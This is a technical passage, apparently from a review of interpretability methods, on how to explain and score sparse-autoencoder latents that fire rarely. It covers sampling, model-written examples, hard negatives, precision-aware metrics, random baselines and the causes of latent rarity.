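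A language model can also filter the text, though this takes more compute. In a 2024 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Turner, Jermyn and Batson had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for their relevance to each of four concepts. These snippets, about 20 million tokens in total, did not contain enough relevant text for a latent associated with the Golden Gate Bridge. For the other three concepts, the latents mostly did not activate even on snippets that Claude rated highly relevant. For example, a snippet about nerve growth in the spinal cord received the top rating for neuroscience but did not activate the "brain sciences" latent.

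Search also biases the sample, because it favours texts that resemble the examples already found. If a latent has two uses and the first few examples show only one, the search will mostly return more examples of that use. A researcher can still give these texts to the explainer, but should score the explanation on firings in ordinary text. Otherwise the search query partly determines which examples the explanation has to cover.

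### Having a language model write the texts

When a corpus contains too few examples, a language model can write new ones. Tian and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, 15 activating examples for each latent and asked for similar texts. They left out an explanation of the latent because including one in early trials produced fewer activating texts. In Gemma Scope dictionaries with 1 million latents, an average of 85 to 87% of the new texts activated the latent.

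The model seldom copied long passages. A model-written text and a real example shared five or more tokens in 3.1% of pairs, slightly less often than two real examples did. Two model-written texts did so in 4.3% of pairs. Human raters examined 62 model-written texts that had failed to activate their latent and could not distinguish 79% of them from the real examples. The same was true of 83% of the real activating examples included as a control. The failures thus seem to come mostly from the latents rather than from poor writing.

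These results exclude most latents that fire on fewer than about one token in 133,000, because Tian and colleagues needed 15 examples per latent from 2 million tokens. With only two examples, a model would have too little evidence to identify which of their shared properties matters.

Writing texts from an explanation is riskier. EleutherAI asked a model to write ten texts for each of 300 explanations and found that, for many explanations, none of the ten activated the latent. Texts that do activate a latent may still cover only part of what it responds to. For a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the model might write only sentences with "don't". Prompts can narrow the range further. The prompt in *SAEExplainer* (2026) requires sentences of 15 to 30 words in natural, grammatical English, which rules out computer code, tables and other languages.

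### Agents that test hypotheses

An agent can also write a text, check whether the latent fires, and use the result to choose the next text. Each check takes only a short run of the language model, so an agent can learn a lot from very few natural examples. For the latent that fired in three articles about a shipyard strike, the agent could replace the shipyard with a school, remove the official's surname, or describe the same shipyard without a strike.

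Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent of this kind on top of Delphi for a research programme in autumn 2025. They gave it tools to write texts that should activate the latent, texts that should not, pairs that differ in one element, and texts designed to break its current explanation. The agent corrected some errors, such as for one latent whose firings Delphi had attributed to the word "on", which the agent found responds to nouns related to television. On average, it scored no better than Delphi, with 81.6% against 83.8% over 27 latents.

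The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per latent, or $390,000 to $1.7 million for a million latents. Paulo and colleagues estimated that a million single-step explanations would cost $200. Agents are therefore practical only for selected latents. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that turns successful revisions into reusable instructions for later latents, which could avoid some repeated work.

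*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports better results. For each explanation, its agent writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 similar ones that should not, then revises the explanation up to four times. One of the revisions ranked above the original for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because with four revisions and one original, a revision would rank first 80% of the time even if all five were equally good.

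Agents can also overfit to the score. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could score its own explanations, and in one run it tried 45 rephrasings to gain two percentage points. A fair final score requires examples that were not used in these revisions. Common latents have enough examples for separate explaining, revising and scoring sets, but rare ones often do not. Texts written by an agent cannot replace the missing examples, because they show what can activate a latent rather than what usually does.

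### Training a specialised dictionary

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) changed the sparse autoencoder instead of the text sample. They continued training a general-purpose autoencoder on text from one field, where concepts that are rare elsewhere occur often.

For their physics experiment, they started with a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Google's Gemma 2B, trained on a collection of web pages called OpenWebText. They used 9,200 tokens from physics papers as a query, selected 13.9 million tokens of related text from OpenWebText, and trained on these for 1,000 steps. They compared three ways of selecting the text:

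- **Keyword search (BM25)** ranks documents by the words they share with the query, with more weight on unusual words.
- **Dense retrieval** converts the query and the documents into vectors and ranks the documents by similarity.
- **TracIn** estimates whether training on a document would also reduce the autoencoder's error on the query. It takes the dot product of the two loss gradients, ∇L(document) · ∇L(query). Since this is expensive, Muhamed and colleagues applied it only to the top 1% from one of the other searches.

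The test for each dictionary was to replace Gemma's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measure how well the model still predicted physics text. TracIn did slightly better than dense retrieval, followed by keyword search and then by further training on all of OpenWebText. Keyword search did much worse on physics questions and instructions, which are written differently from papers. Repeated training on the query text itself helped on papers but hurt on instructions. An experiment on toxic text, which used a 4,072-token query to select 5.25 million tokens, gave broadly similar results.

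The specialised dictionaries also represented more of the rare words. For each latent, Muhamed and colleagues listed the ten tokens that its decoder direction promotes most strongly. With dense retrieval, these lists included a larger share of the tokens that rarely occur in physics papers, many of them physics terms.

To test whether the new latents were useful, they trained a classifier on a small language model, Pythia-70M, to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was male and every nurse female. Removing latents related to gender should make the classifier rely on profession instead. For the specialised version, they used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens and trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents on those tokens. The table shows accuracy for whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession the classifier got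 wrong most often.

| Dictionary | Latents removed | Latents removed, classifier retrained |
|---|---|---|
| General, 32,768 latents | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised, 32,768 latents | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to 4,096 latents | 78.8% | 88.5% |

At full width, specialisation added 12.5 percentage points, but retraining the classifier removed nearly all of this advantage. The benefit was larger and more lasting when the general dictionary was too small to contain the relevant concepts.

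Specialisation alone did not make the latents easier to explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote explanations from the ten strongest examples and tested each on five activating and five non-activating texts. The specialised dictionaries scored no better than the baseline unless Muhamed and colleagues also changed the training loss. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it favours common concepts even within a specialised field. They replaced the average with a "tilted" loss:

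$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

Here *Lᵢ* is the loss on example *i*, and a larger *t* gives more weight to the worst examples. If 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 3, the average is 1.02, but the tilted loss at *t* = 10 is 2.54. Muhamed and colleagues set *t* to 500 or more, which makes the tilted loss almost equal to the largest single loss.

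Muhamed and colleagues attribute the tilted dictionaries' higher explanation scores to coarser latents that fire more broadly. Such latents may be easier to describe, so the higher scores may not mean that rare concepts became easier to explain. The method also requires knowing in advance which field to search. Further training changes what the latents respond to, so an explanation of a specialised latent may not fit the same-numbered latent in the original dictionary. Someone evaluating an existing million-latent dictionary can therefore reuse the search methods but not the specialised dictionary.

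### When to report "not enough examples"

A workable rule is to count the separate documents in which a latent fires, after removing copies:

- **140 or more:** run the standard evaluation.
- **20 to 139:** use at least ten documents for explaining and ten for scoring, and publish both numbers with the score.
- **Fewer than 20:** report "not enough examples", together with the number of documents and the sample searched.

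The limit of 20 examples, ten for explaining and ten for scoring, is a convention with some basis. Ten is the smallest number of examples that Paulo and colleagues tested for writing explanations. Ten scoring examples are enough to include one from each tenth of the latent's activation range, though a score from so few is still noisy. Texts found by a search or written by a language model can count only towards the ten for explaining.

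If a latent fires once in a million tokens and never in bursts, a sample needs about 28 million tokens to have a 95% chance of including 20 documents where it fires. If the latent fires once in 100 million tokens, the sample needs about 2.8 billion. In the usual sample of ten million tokens, every ultra-rare latent falls below the limit because it fires fewer than ten times. Any average score should appear with the share of latents that lacked enough examples, since the average excludes them.

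## Scoring an explanation of a latent that almost never fires

A poor explanation of a rare latent can get a high score even when the latent has enough examples. Half the texts in the standard test activate the latent, compared with perhaps one in 100,000 ordinary texts. A judge can therefore do well on the test and still be wrong about nearly every ordinary text it labels as activating the latent.

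### From a balanced test to ordinary text

Suppose a judge using an explanation accepts 90% of the texts that activate a latent and wrongly accepts 5% of the others. On a balanced test, its accuracy is 92.5%, the average of 90% and 95%. Now suppose the latent fires in 1 text in 100,000. If each text has 32 tokens and the latent fires once in each activating text, it fires on about one token in 3.2 million, which makes it ultra-rare. Ten million ordinary texts then contain 100 activating ones, and the judge accepts 90 of them. It also accepts about 500,000 of the others, so fewer than 1 in 5,000 of the texts it accepts activate the latent.

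Recall is the share of activating texts that the judge accepts, and precision is the share of accepted texts that really activate the latent. If a fraction π of all texts activate the latent, and the judge accepts a fraction *r* of those and a fraction *f* of the others, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Balanced accuracy does not depend on how rare the latent is, but precision falls almost in proportion to π. In the example, for half of the accepted texts to be real, the judge could wrongly accept only about 1 in 111,000 non-activating texts. A test with 100 non-activating texts cannot measure such a small rate. Even if the judge rejects all 100, its true rate of wrong acceptances could be as high as 3% (with 95% confidence), and then only about 1 in 3,300 accepted texts would be real.

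Testing on ordinary text instead would be expensive. Judging the ten million texts in the example would cost about $588 for a single latent, at the price Paulo and colleagues give for detection.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested how well 18 measures detect that an explanation is too narrow or too broad. They took the correct labels for which inputs match a unit's concept and removed half of the positive labels at random to imitate a narrow explanation. To imitate a broad one, they added as many wrong positive labels as there were correct ones. The score from a reliable measure should fall in both cases. The table shows the effect of doubling the positive labels for a latent that fires in 1 text in 100,000, if the judge makes no mistakes. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

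| Measure | Correct explanation | Explanation twice as broad |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.999995 |
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 |

When Oikarinen and colleagues doubled the labels in experiments on real units, balanced accuracy fell by more than 0.001 for only 54% of units, while F1 fell by that much for 99.8%. Precision also fell when labels were added, but often did not when labels were removed, so it is not enough alone. Five measures passed both the added-label and removed-label tests: F1, intersection over union, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. The other measures failed mostly because of units that fire rarely. In simulations with units that fire on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall fell when labels were added.

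Using F1 does not help if the test set stays balanced, because precision on a balanced test can still be high. It is 95% for the judge in the first example. Oikarinen and colleagues saw the same problem with Pearson correlation. It passed when they sampled inputs uniformly but failed when half of the sample was the most strongly activating inputs.

Random non-activating texts are still common in published tests. *DECODE* (2026), a study of why automated explanations fail, uses them for its scores. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), SAEBench tests each latent on 4 activating and 10 random texts and reports plain accuracy, so a judge that rejects every text would score 71%.

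Precision can be low partly because the judge mistakenly accepts texts that don't match the explanation. Rechecking only the accepted texts with a stronger judge takes little compute. If the stronger judge rejects most of the false positives, the explanation was better than its precision suggested.

### The latent for "can't stop"

Gao and colleagues illustrate the problem with a feature that Bills and colleagues found, which fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". An explanation that covered every "stop" still scored highly. It had good recall, because the feature's activating texts all contain "stop", but poor precision.

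Gao and colleagues argue that this failure gets worse as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. As an invented example, suppose 1 text in 500 contains "stop", and a latent fires on 1 in 200 of those, or 1 text in 100,000 overall. The explanation "the word 'stop'" has a precision of 0.5%. But about four in five random samples of 100 non-activating texts contain no "stop", so a careful judge would usually get a perfect score. If a latent in a wider dictionary fires on only a tenth of the texts that activate the first, perhaps those with "can't stop" in song lyrics, the same explanation's precision drops to 0.05%, while its expected score stays at about 0.999.

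*SAEExplainer* gives two recent examples of explanations that are too broad. Neuronpedia explained one latent as web development instructions, but texts written to fit that description did not activate it at all. The new explainer identified the topic as the Dart programming language, and texts based on that explanation activated the latent strongly. Another latent's explanation was third-person singular verbs, but the latent responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

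Oikarinen and colleagues found that tests using newly written texts have the opposite bias, favouring explanations that are too narrow. Scoring on natural activating texts measures the recall that these tests miss, so the two kinds of test work best together.

### Neuron to Graph

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure precision directly, but found it extremely expensive with GPT-4 as the judge. They turned to a cheaper method called Neuron to Graph (N2G), which Foote and colleagues had published in 2023, and improved it. N2G describes a latent with short token patterns instead of a sentence, and a program can search for these patterns in large amounts of text without a judge. It works as follows:

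1. Take a random sample of up to 16 firings, each with the text that leads up to it.
2. For each firing, find the shortest suffix that still activates the latent at half its original strength or more. For example, "they told us we can't ever stop" might shrink to "can't ever stop".
3. Replace each remaining token in turn with a meaningless padding token. If the latent still fires, that position becomes a wildcard. Here "ever" might become one, which gives "can't [any token] stop".
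4. Insert a padding token at the beginning to check whether the latent depends on the position in the passage.
5. Combine the patterns from all the firings.
6. Take up to 16 other random firings and count how many match a pattern. This share is the recall.
7. Find matches in other text and count how many actually activate the latent. This share is the precision.

For one latent, the N2G patterns had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, so the latent nearly always fired where they matched, but they missed almost half of its firings. For another, precision was 0.06 and recall 0.05. The second latent may still be meaningful, because N2G captures only very simple patterns. N2G could describe a latent for the phrase "industrial action" well, but not one for labour disputes in general.

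One advantage of N2G for rare latents is that measuring precision does not require many activating examples. A program can search billions of tokens for "can't stop" and run the language model only on the matches. Measuring recall does require many, and the full procedure uses 32 firings, more than three times as many as an ultra-rare latent has in ten million tokens. Recall estimates are also imprecise with so few examples, since a recall of 0.56 measured on 16 firings has a standard error of about 0.12.

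### Harder non-activating texts

A sentence explaining a latent can describe more than a token pattern can, but testing its precision requires non-activating texts that the judge could plausibly mistake for activating ones. Random texts seldom contain the relevant word, so they cannot show whether the latent responds to the word in general or only in a certain context.

Hard negatives are non-activating texts that resemble the activating ones. Paulo and colleagues suggest finding them through latents with similar decoder directions, since feature splitting often produces such groups. For latents *i* and *j* with decoder columns *dᵢ* and *dⱼ*, the similarity is

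$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\,\lVert d_j \rVert}$$

A researcher ranks the other latents by this value and collects texts on which one of the closest latents fires but the target does not. For the "can't stop" latent, the neighbours might fire on "stop" in road directions or on "won't quit". The judge then has to use the details of the explanation and not just its topic.

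Paulo and colleagues proposed this design but did not test it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a version of it. For each latent, it tests explanations on up to 50 activating texts, 50 random inactive texts, and up to 50 hard negatives, which are inactive texts on which a latent with a similar decoder direction fires. It reports the scores on random and hard negatives separately. Two language models write explanations, and each judges the other's. But the evaluation set has only about 500,000 tokens, so a rare latent would fire fewer than ten times in it.

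According to *Automated Interpretability*, Delphi has another way to find hard negatives: it embeds activating and non-activating texts, then selects the non-activating texts closest to the activating ones. This finds texts on similar subjects but may miss those that share only a crucial word. Adding non-activating texts that contain the firing token would cover that case. Delphi also has an explainer that takes non-activating examples along with activating ones, which could help it avoid overly broad explanations. The test should not reuse those examples.

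Hard negatives are usually much easier to collect than activating examples. If ten neighbouring latents each fire in ten documents where the target is silent, they supply 100 hard negatives. Some of these may be unfair, though, because two neighbouring latents sometimes respond to the same concept and split its occurrences in a way no short sentence could describe. The judge would then reject very few of the hard negatives, even with the best possible explanation.

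Hard negatives are also far more common in the test than in ordinary text, so the error rate on them cannot go directly into the precision formula, but it can still give an upper limit on precision. Suppose 1 in 500 texts contains other uses of "stop", and the judge accepts 60% of them. The judge then wrongly accepts at least 0.12% of all texts. If the latent fires in 1 text in 100,000 and recall is 90%, precision is at most 0.74%.

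### What random baselines score

A score also has to be compared with a baseline. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, random explanations scored 0.51, and explanations for an autoencoder with random weights scored 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. Trained autoencoders scored about 0.2 higher, so their latents are clearly easier to explain.

Other baselines come much closer to the trained autoencoder's scores. In one baseline, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept each decoder column at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. This baseline had a mean score of 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder. But training could still freely change the encoder, which determines when each latent fires, so it is unsurprising that many latents were easy to explain. A baseline with a frozen random encoder is a stricter test. About 30% of its latents scored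 above 0.7, although training had adjusted only their thresholds and decoder directions. The tests excluded latents that fire on fewer than one token in a million, so they do not cover ultra-rare latents.

The language model itself can also be random. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions:

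- the original model before any training;
- a trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings left in place.

They then explained 100 latents from each autoencoder and scored the explanations by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and differed more for small models. In a control where each token got a new random vector every time it occurred, scores were near chance.

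The random models probably scored well because each word still had a consistent vector. Their latents tended to fire on one or a few tokens, which are easy to describe. For example, a latent from an untrained model fired on "trainers" in texts about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. In the trained models, some latents fired on many different tokens and still scored well. Heap and colleagues treat these as a sign of more complex features. They argue only that average explanation scores cannot show whether sparse autoencoders learn anything from trained models.

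A latent can be rare because it fires on a rare word. One that fires on an unusual surname, for example, would be easy to explain but might reflect little more than the surname's embedding. A useful baseline is therefore an explanation that just lists the tokens on which the latent fires in the examples used to write the explanation. If the full explanation scores no higher than this list, there is no evidence that it captures anything about context.

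### How noisy the score is

If the judge's true accuracy is *p* and the test has *n* independent texts, the standard error of the score is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table applies this formula to a true accuracy of 0.75.

| Test texts | Standard error | Range for 95% of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14 (SAEBench) | 0.12 | 0.52 to 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.56 to 0.94 |
| 100 (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*) | 0.04 | 0.67 to 0.83 |
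| 200 (Paulo and colleagues) | 0.03 | 0.69 to 0.81 |

When an explanation is scored on only 20 texts, luck can make a mediocre one look excellent. If 1,000 explanations all had a true accuracy of 0.75, about 91 of them would score 0.9 or higher. With 200 texts, almost none would. A list of the best-explained rare latents will therefore include many whose explanations scored well by luck, unless the researcher tests them again on new texts.

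When activating texts are scarce, adding non-activating texts makes the score only a little more precise. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to activating and non-activating texts, so the smaller group limits its precision. If the judge is right 75% of the time in each group, ten activating and ten non-activating texts give a standard error of 0.10. With 100 non-activating texts it falls to 0.07, and even an unlimited number would not lower it much further.

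Averages over many latents are far more reliable than individual scores. With 20 texts for each of 1,000 latents, the choice of texts adds a standard error of only about 0.003 to the average. A researcher can therefore compare groups of rare and common latents even when individual scores are too noisy to use. However, averaging does not remove the bias from easy non-activating texts.

### Telling a bad explanation from an uninterpretable latent

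A low score can mean that the explainer missed a clear pattern or that there was none to find. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) separates these cases by testing latents without writing explanations. It considers a latent interpretable if a person can tell activating texts from non-activating ones after seeing a few examples.

Their main test is intruder detection. The evaluator sees five 32-token snippets, four that activate the latent and one that activates only other latents, and has to pick out this "intruder". Random guessing is right 20% of the time. The test marks the firing tokens in the four activating snippets and random tokens in the intruder. It marks as many tokens in the intruder as the average in the other four, which reduces the risk that the evaluator can find the intruder by counting marks, a shortcut Chen found in fuzzing tests.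 All four activating snippets come from the same tenth of the latent's activation range, so the test can also compare strong and weak firings.

Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 latents from four autoencoders, each with about 32,000 latents, trained on the small language model SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 64% of the time on average, and 78% of the time when the snippets came from the strongest firings. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the latents and below 30% for only one in seven. Most latents therefore had a pattern that people could recognise without an explanation. The results for individual latents are rough, since the evaluators usually saw only 10 to 20 questions for each.

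Language models can do the same task at scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.83 with human accuracy. Most latents were somewhat more interpretable to humans than to the model, so the model does not seem to rely on patterns that people cannot see. Smaller models did much worse, and Llama 3.1 8B reached only 27% accuracy. Human accuracy correlated more strongly with fuzzing scores (0.77) than with detection scores (0.48).

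A cheaper test, example embedding scoring, uses a small embedding model. It takes a set of activating texts, a set of non-activating texts and one more text from each group as a query. For the activating query *q*, it calculates

$$\Delta_+ = \text{mean similarity of } q \text{ to activating texts} - \text{mean similarity of } q \text{ to non-activating texts}$$

It does the same for the non-activating query with the two groups swapped. If activating texts form a cluster, both differences tend to be positive. The resulting scores correlated with human intruder detection at 0.78 after Paulo and Belrose trained the embedding model on similar tasks, and at 0.42 without that training.

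These tests make good use of scarce examples, because none have to be set aside for writing an explanation. If a latent has only 20 documents, all of them can be used. That is too few to test each tenth of the activation range separately, which would take at least 40 snippets, so a researcher would have to use wider ranges, such as a stronger and a weaker half. The four snippets should come from different documents, because a shared news story could reveal the intruder. Some intruders should be hard negatives, because random ones are too easy to spot, for the same reason as random non-activating texts. For example, four snippets with "can't stop" and one about gardening would show only that the latent has something to do with stopping.

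If evaluators find the intruder easily but the explanation scores badly, the explanation is probably at fault and worth rewriting. If evaluators also struggle to find the intruder, the latent may have no pattern, or the pattern may not be visible in short snippets. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent with a detection score of 0.6 that makes the model produce words related to reputation. Its effect on the output is easier to describe than the texts that activate it.

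A latent can also pass both tests and still be unreliable. Tian and colleagues define a latent's sensitivity as the share of their model-written texts that activate it. In a Gemma Scope dictionary with 1 million latents, 1,347 of the latents they tested had explanation scores of at least 0.9, but 82 of these had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less. Even a well-written explanation of such a latent will have low precision, and rewriting it would not help, because the latent often does not activate on texts that fit its pattern.

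### A scoring protocol

The following protocol is for latents that fire in at least 20 separate documents, the minimum for scoring at all:

1. **Set the test documents aside before writing the explanation.** Use 100 activating texts if possible and at least ten, from across the activation range. Report recall as a count. If the judge accepts ten out of ten, the true recall could still be as low as 74% (with 95% confidence).
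2. **Use two sets of non-activating texts.** Take 100 random texts and at least 50 hard negatives, some from latents with similar decoder directions and some that contain the firing token. Report the share that the judge rejects in each set separately.
3. **Estimate precision.** Search a large corpus for texts that seem to fit the explanation, have the judge read them, and run the language model on those it accepts. The share that activates the latent is probably an optimistic estimate, because the judge would also accept some texts that the search did not find.
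4. **Run the baselines.** Score an explanation taken from another latent, and a plain list of firing tokens. For claims about a whole dictionary, also repeat the procedure on an autoencoder trained on a randomised language model.
5. **Test the latent without the explanation.** Run intruder detection with both random and hard intruders. If evaluators can't pick out the hard ones either, a low score on hard negatives doesn't show that the explanation is bad.
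6. **Publish the separate results with their sample sizes.** For example, the judge might accept 9 of 10 activating texts and reject 98 of 100 random texts, but only 20 of 50 hard negatives, while evaluators find hard intruders 80% of the time. The balanced accuracy on random texts would be 94%, yet the explanation is clearly too broad, and a better one should be possible.

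## What a rarely firing latent can represent

How well a rare latent can be explained depends on why it rarely fires. It may respond to a rare concept, to a small part of a common one, or to a narrow range of something continuous, such as dates. It may also respond to nothing in particular, because training ended too early or nearly stopped it from firing. Firing frequency alone cannot distinguish these cases, but each has other signs.

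### Rare concepts

The best evidence that rare concepts get their own latents is the study by Templeton and colleagues of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They chose 100 to 200 concepts per category, all of them single words with few other common meanings, and looked for a matching latent in three steps:

1. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt that named the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents fired on the last token.
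2. They took the five latents that fired most strongly and had Sonnet write an explanation of each.
3. A human rater decided whether any explanation named the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

The rater was fairly strict, rejecting an explanation about mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman but just barely accepting one about mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman.

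When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the concept frequencies by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. The table applies this threshold to a sample of ten million tokens, assuming that mentions are independent.

| Width | Alive latents | Threshold frequency | Expected mentions in the sample | Chance of no mentions |
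|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million | 10 | under 0.01% |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 3.7 | 2.5% |
| 34 million | 12 million | 1 in 12 million | 0.8 | 43% |

If a concept appeared at the threshold frequency and a latent in the widest dictionary fired once per mention, the latent would look dead in 43% of samples of this length, and more often if the mentions came in bursts. Some of the 65% of latents that Templeton and colleagues counted as dead may be of this kind. The threshold also depends on the sample. A longer sample would find more alive latents, and the threshold frequency would then be closer to one divided by the number of alive latents, or even above it.

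However, a latent can fire more or less often than its concept's name occurs. Templeton and colleagues counted mentions by searching for the name with a space on each side. This counts the verb "lead" as a chemical element and misses names followed by a comma. Latents can also fire where the name is absent. Many of the country latents fire on descriptions of the country, and the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires on texts about the bridge in other languages and weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. A latent can also fire on several tokens per mention, or miss many mentions. So if a concept's name occurs once in 12 million tokens, its latent might fire several times as often as that, or less often.

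Even the widest dictionary left many rare concepts without latents. It lacked latents for many London boroughs, although Sonnet could name dozens of streets in many of the boroughs. It is also unclear whether a concept must be frequent in the language model's training text or in the autoencoder's to get a latent, because Templeton and colleagues used very similar text for both.

A latent for a rare concept should fire on most mentions of it, in varied contexts. The 4-million-latent dictionary, for example, has latents for Rosalind Franklin and Amelia Earhart, and the person's name may be most of the explanation of such a latent. To check this, a researcher can search a large corpus for the name, run the model on the matches and count how many activate the latent.

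### Fragments of common concepts

Feature splitting can produce rare latents from a common concept. In the widest dictionary of Templeton and colleagues, eleven San Francisco latents replaced a single one. If the single latent fired on one token in 20,000, it would fire 500 times in ten million tokens. Eleven latents that divided those firings equally would each fire about 45 times and count as rare, even though the text mentioned San Francisco just as often.

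A fragment fires on only a small share of the concept's mentions, and its neighbours fire on the rest. Latents for separate but related things also have similar decoder directions, so similarity alone does not identify a fragment. For example, the neighbours of the Golden Gate Bridge latent include latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio and, further away, latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite.

A better test is to compare the rare latent with the latents of a narrower dictionary for the same layer of the same model. If one of those latents fires on nearly all of the rare latent's examples and on many related texts, the rare latent is probably a fragment. If the narrower dictionary has no such latent, as with the earthquake latents, the rare latent seems to represent something new. Some cases are ambiguous. For example, a latent for Solano County, near San Francisco, could count as a rare concept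 or as a fragment of a broader latent for the region.

Fragments are hard to explain because the explanation has to specify which mentions activate the latent. An explainer given only activating examples may produce "San Francisco", which is too broad in the same way that "stop" is too broad for the "can't stop" latent. Texts that activate the neighbouring fragments would make good hard negatives.

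Splitting can also leave gaps in a broader latent, a problem called feature absorption. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a latent for words that start with L. If the dictionary also has a latent for the token "lion", the broader latent may not fire on that word. The explanation "the word 'lion'" would then correctly describe when the specific latent fires, but leave out that this latent may also carry the information about the first letter.

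### Tiles of a continuous structure

Language models may also represent things that vary continuously, such as a date or an angle. The activations for such a feature lie along a curve or surface, called a feature manifold, instead of in a single direction. A dictionary can cover the manifold with many latents that each fire on a small part of it. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders on points on a circle and found that adding latents kept reducing the loss until there were dozens of them.

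They then modelled how training divides *N* latents between features. Feature *i* is active with probability *pᵢ*, and the loss that remains when it gets *nᵢ* latents is *Lᵢ(nᵢ)*. The model assumes that training finds the division with the lowest total loss:

$$\min_{n_1, n_2, \ldots}\ \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

If every feature is either on or off, one latent is enough for each, and the best dictionary of *N* latents covers the *N* most frequent features. This fits the finding that concepts get latents roughly in order of frequency. But if the loss on a manifold keeps falling with each added latent, the thousandth latent for a common manifold may reduce the total loss more than the first latent for a rare concept.

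To calculate how many features get at least one latent, Michaud and colleagues assumed that the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature is proportional to *i*^−(1+α) and that the loss on each feature is proportional to *n*^−β. The number of features covered, *D*, then grows with width as

$$D(N) \propto \begin{cases} N & \text{if } \alpha < \beta \\ N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} & \text{if } \beta < \alpha \end{cases}$$

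With α = 0.34 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide covers only about six times as many features. The value for α comes from scaling laws for language models, a method Michaud and colleagues call highly speculative, and β comes from their experiments on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions. In one simulation, where the most common feature was a manifold and the others were on or off, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features.

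Tiling would also produce many rare latents. If a manifold is active on 1% of tokens and 10,000 latents tile it, with one active at a time, each latent fires on one token in a million on average. So a dictionary could be full of ultra-rare latents and still have none for many rare concepts.

It is unclear whether real dictionaries tile manifolds this way. In the experiments on circles and hollow spheres, the feature always had the same intensity when it was active. When Michaud and colleagues let the intensity vary, which they consider more realistic, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. Neighbouring tiles should also have almost identical decoder directions, but they found few latents with such a close neighbour in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. In some of these dictionaries, 10 to 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour.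 They examined these latents in one dictionary of 262,000, and every nearest neighbour was dead in a sample of over 250 million tokens. Many of the latents that did fire responded to single digits or letters. They suspect that training may have begun to tile a manifold and then silenced one latent of each pair.

The best sign of tiling would be a series of latents whose decoder directions change gradually and whose examples follow an order, such as mentions of the 1840s, the 1850s and the 1860s. An explanation of one of these latents has to state where its range begins and ends. A handful of examples rarely shows these limits, but the neighbouring latents might.

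### Undertrained latents

A latent may also be rare, or hard to describe, because training ended before it settled on a pattern. Over *T* training tokens, the average latent in a dictionary of width *n* with *k* active latents per token fires *kT*/*n* times. If *T* grows only as *n* to the power 0.65, the rate that Gao and colleagues found on GPT-4, then at a fixed *k*

$$\frac{kT}{n} \propto n^{-0.35}$$

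so a dictionary 100 times as wide gives its average latent only a fifth as many firings, which is why Gao and colleagues expect the trend to break at some width.

Rare latents fire far fewer times during training than the average latent. In the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used for their widest dictionary, a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 would fire 4 million times, while one that fires on one in ten million would fire 4,000 times. Templeton and colleagues point out that if an autoencoder must encounter each concept a fixed number of times to learn it, the training text has to grow in proportion to the number of latents. But when they looked for the lowest loss at a given amount of compute, the best width grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps. Choosing the training length this way may therefore leave rare latents less well trained as dictionaries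 widen.

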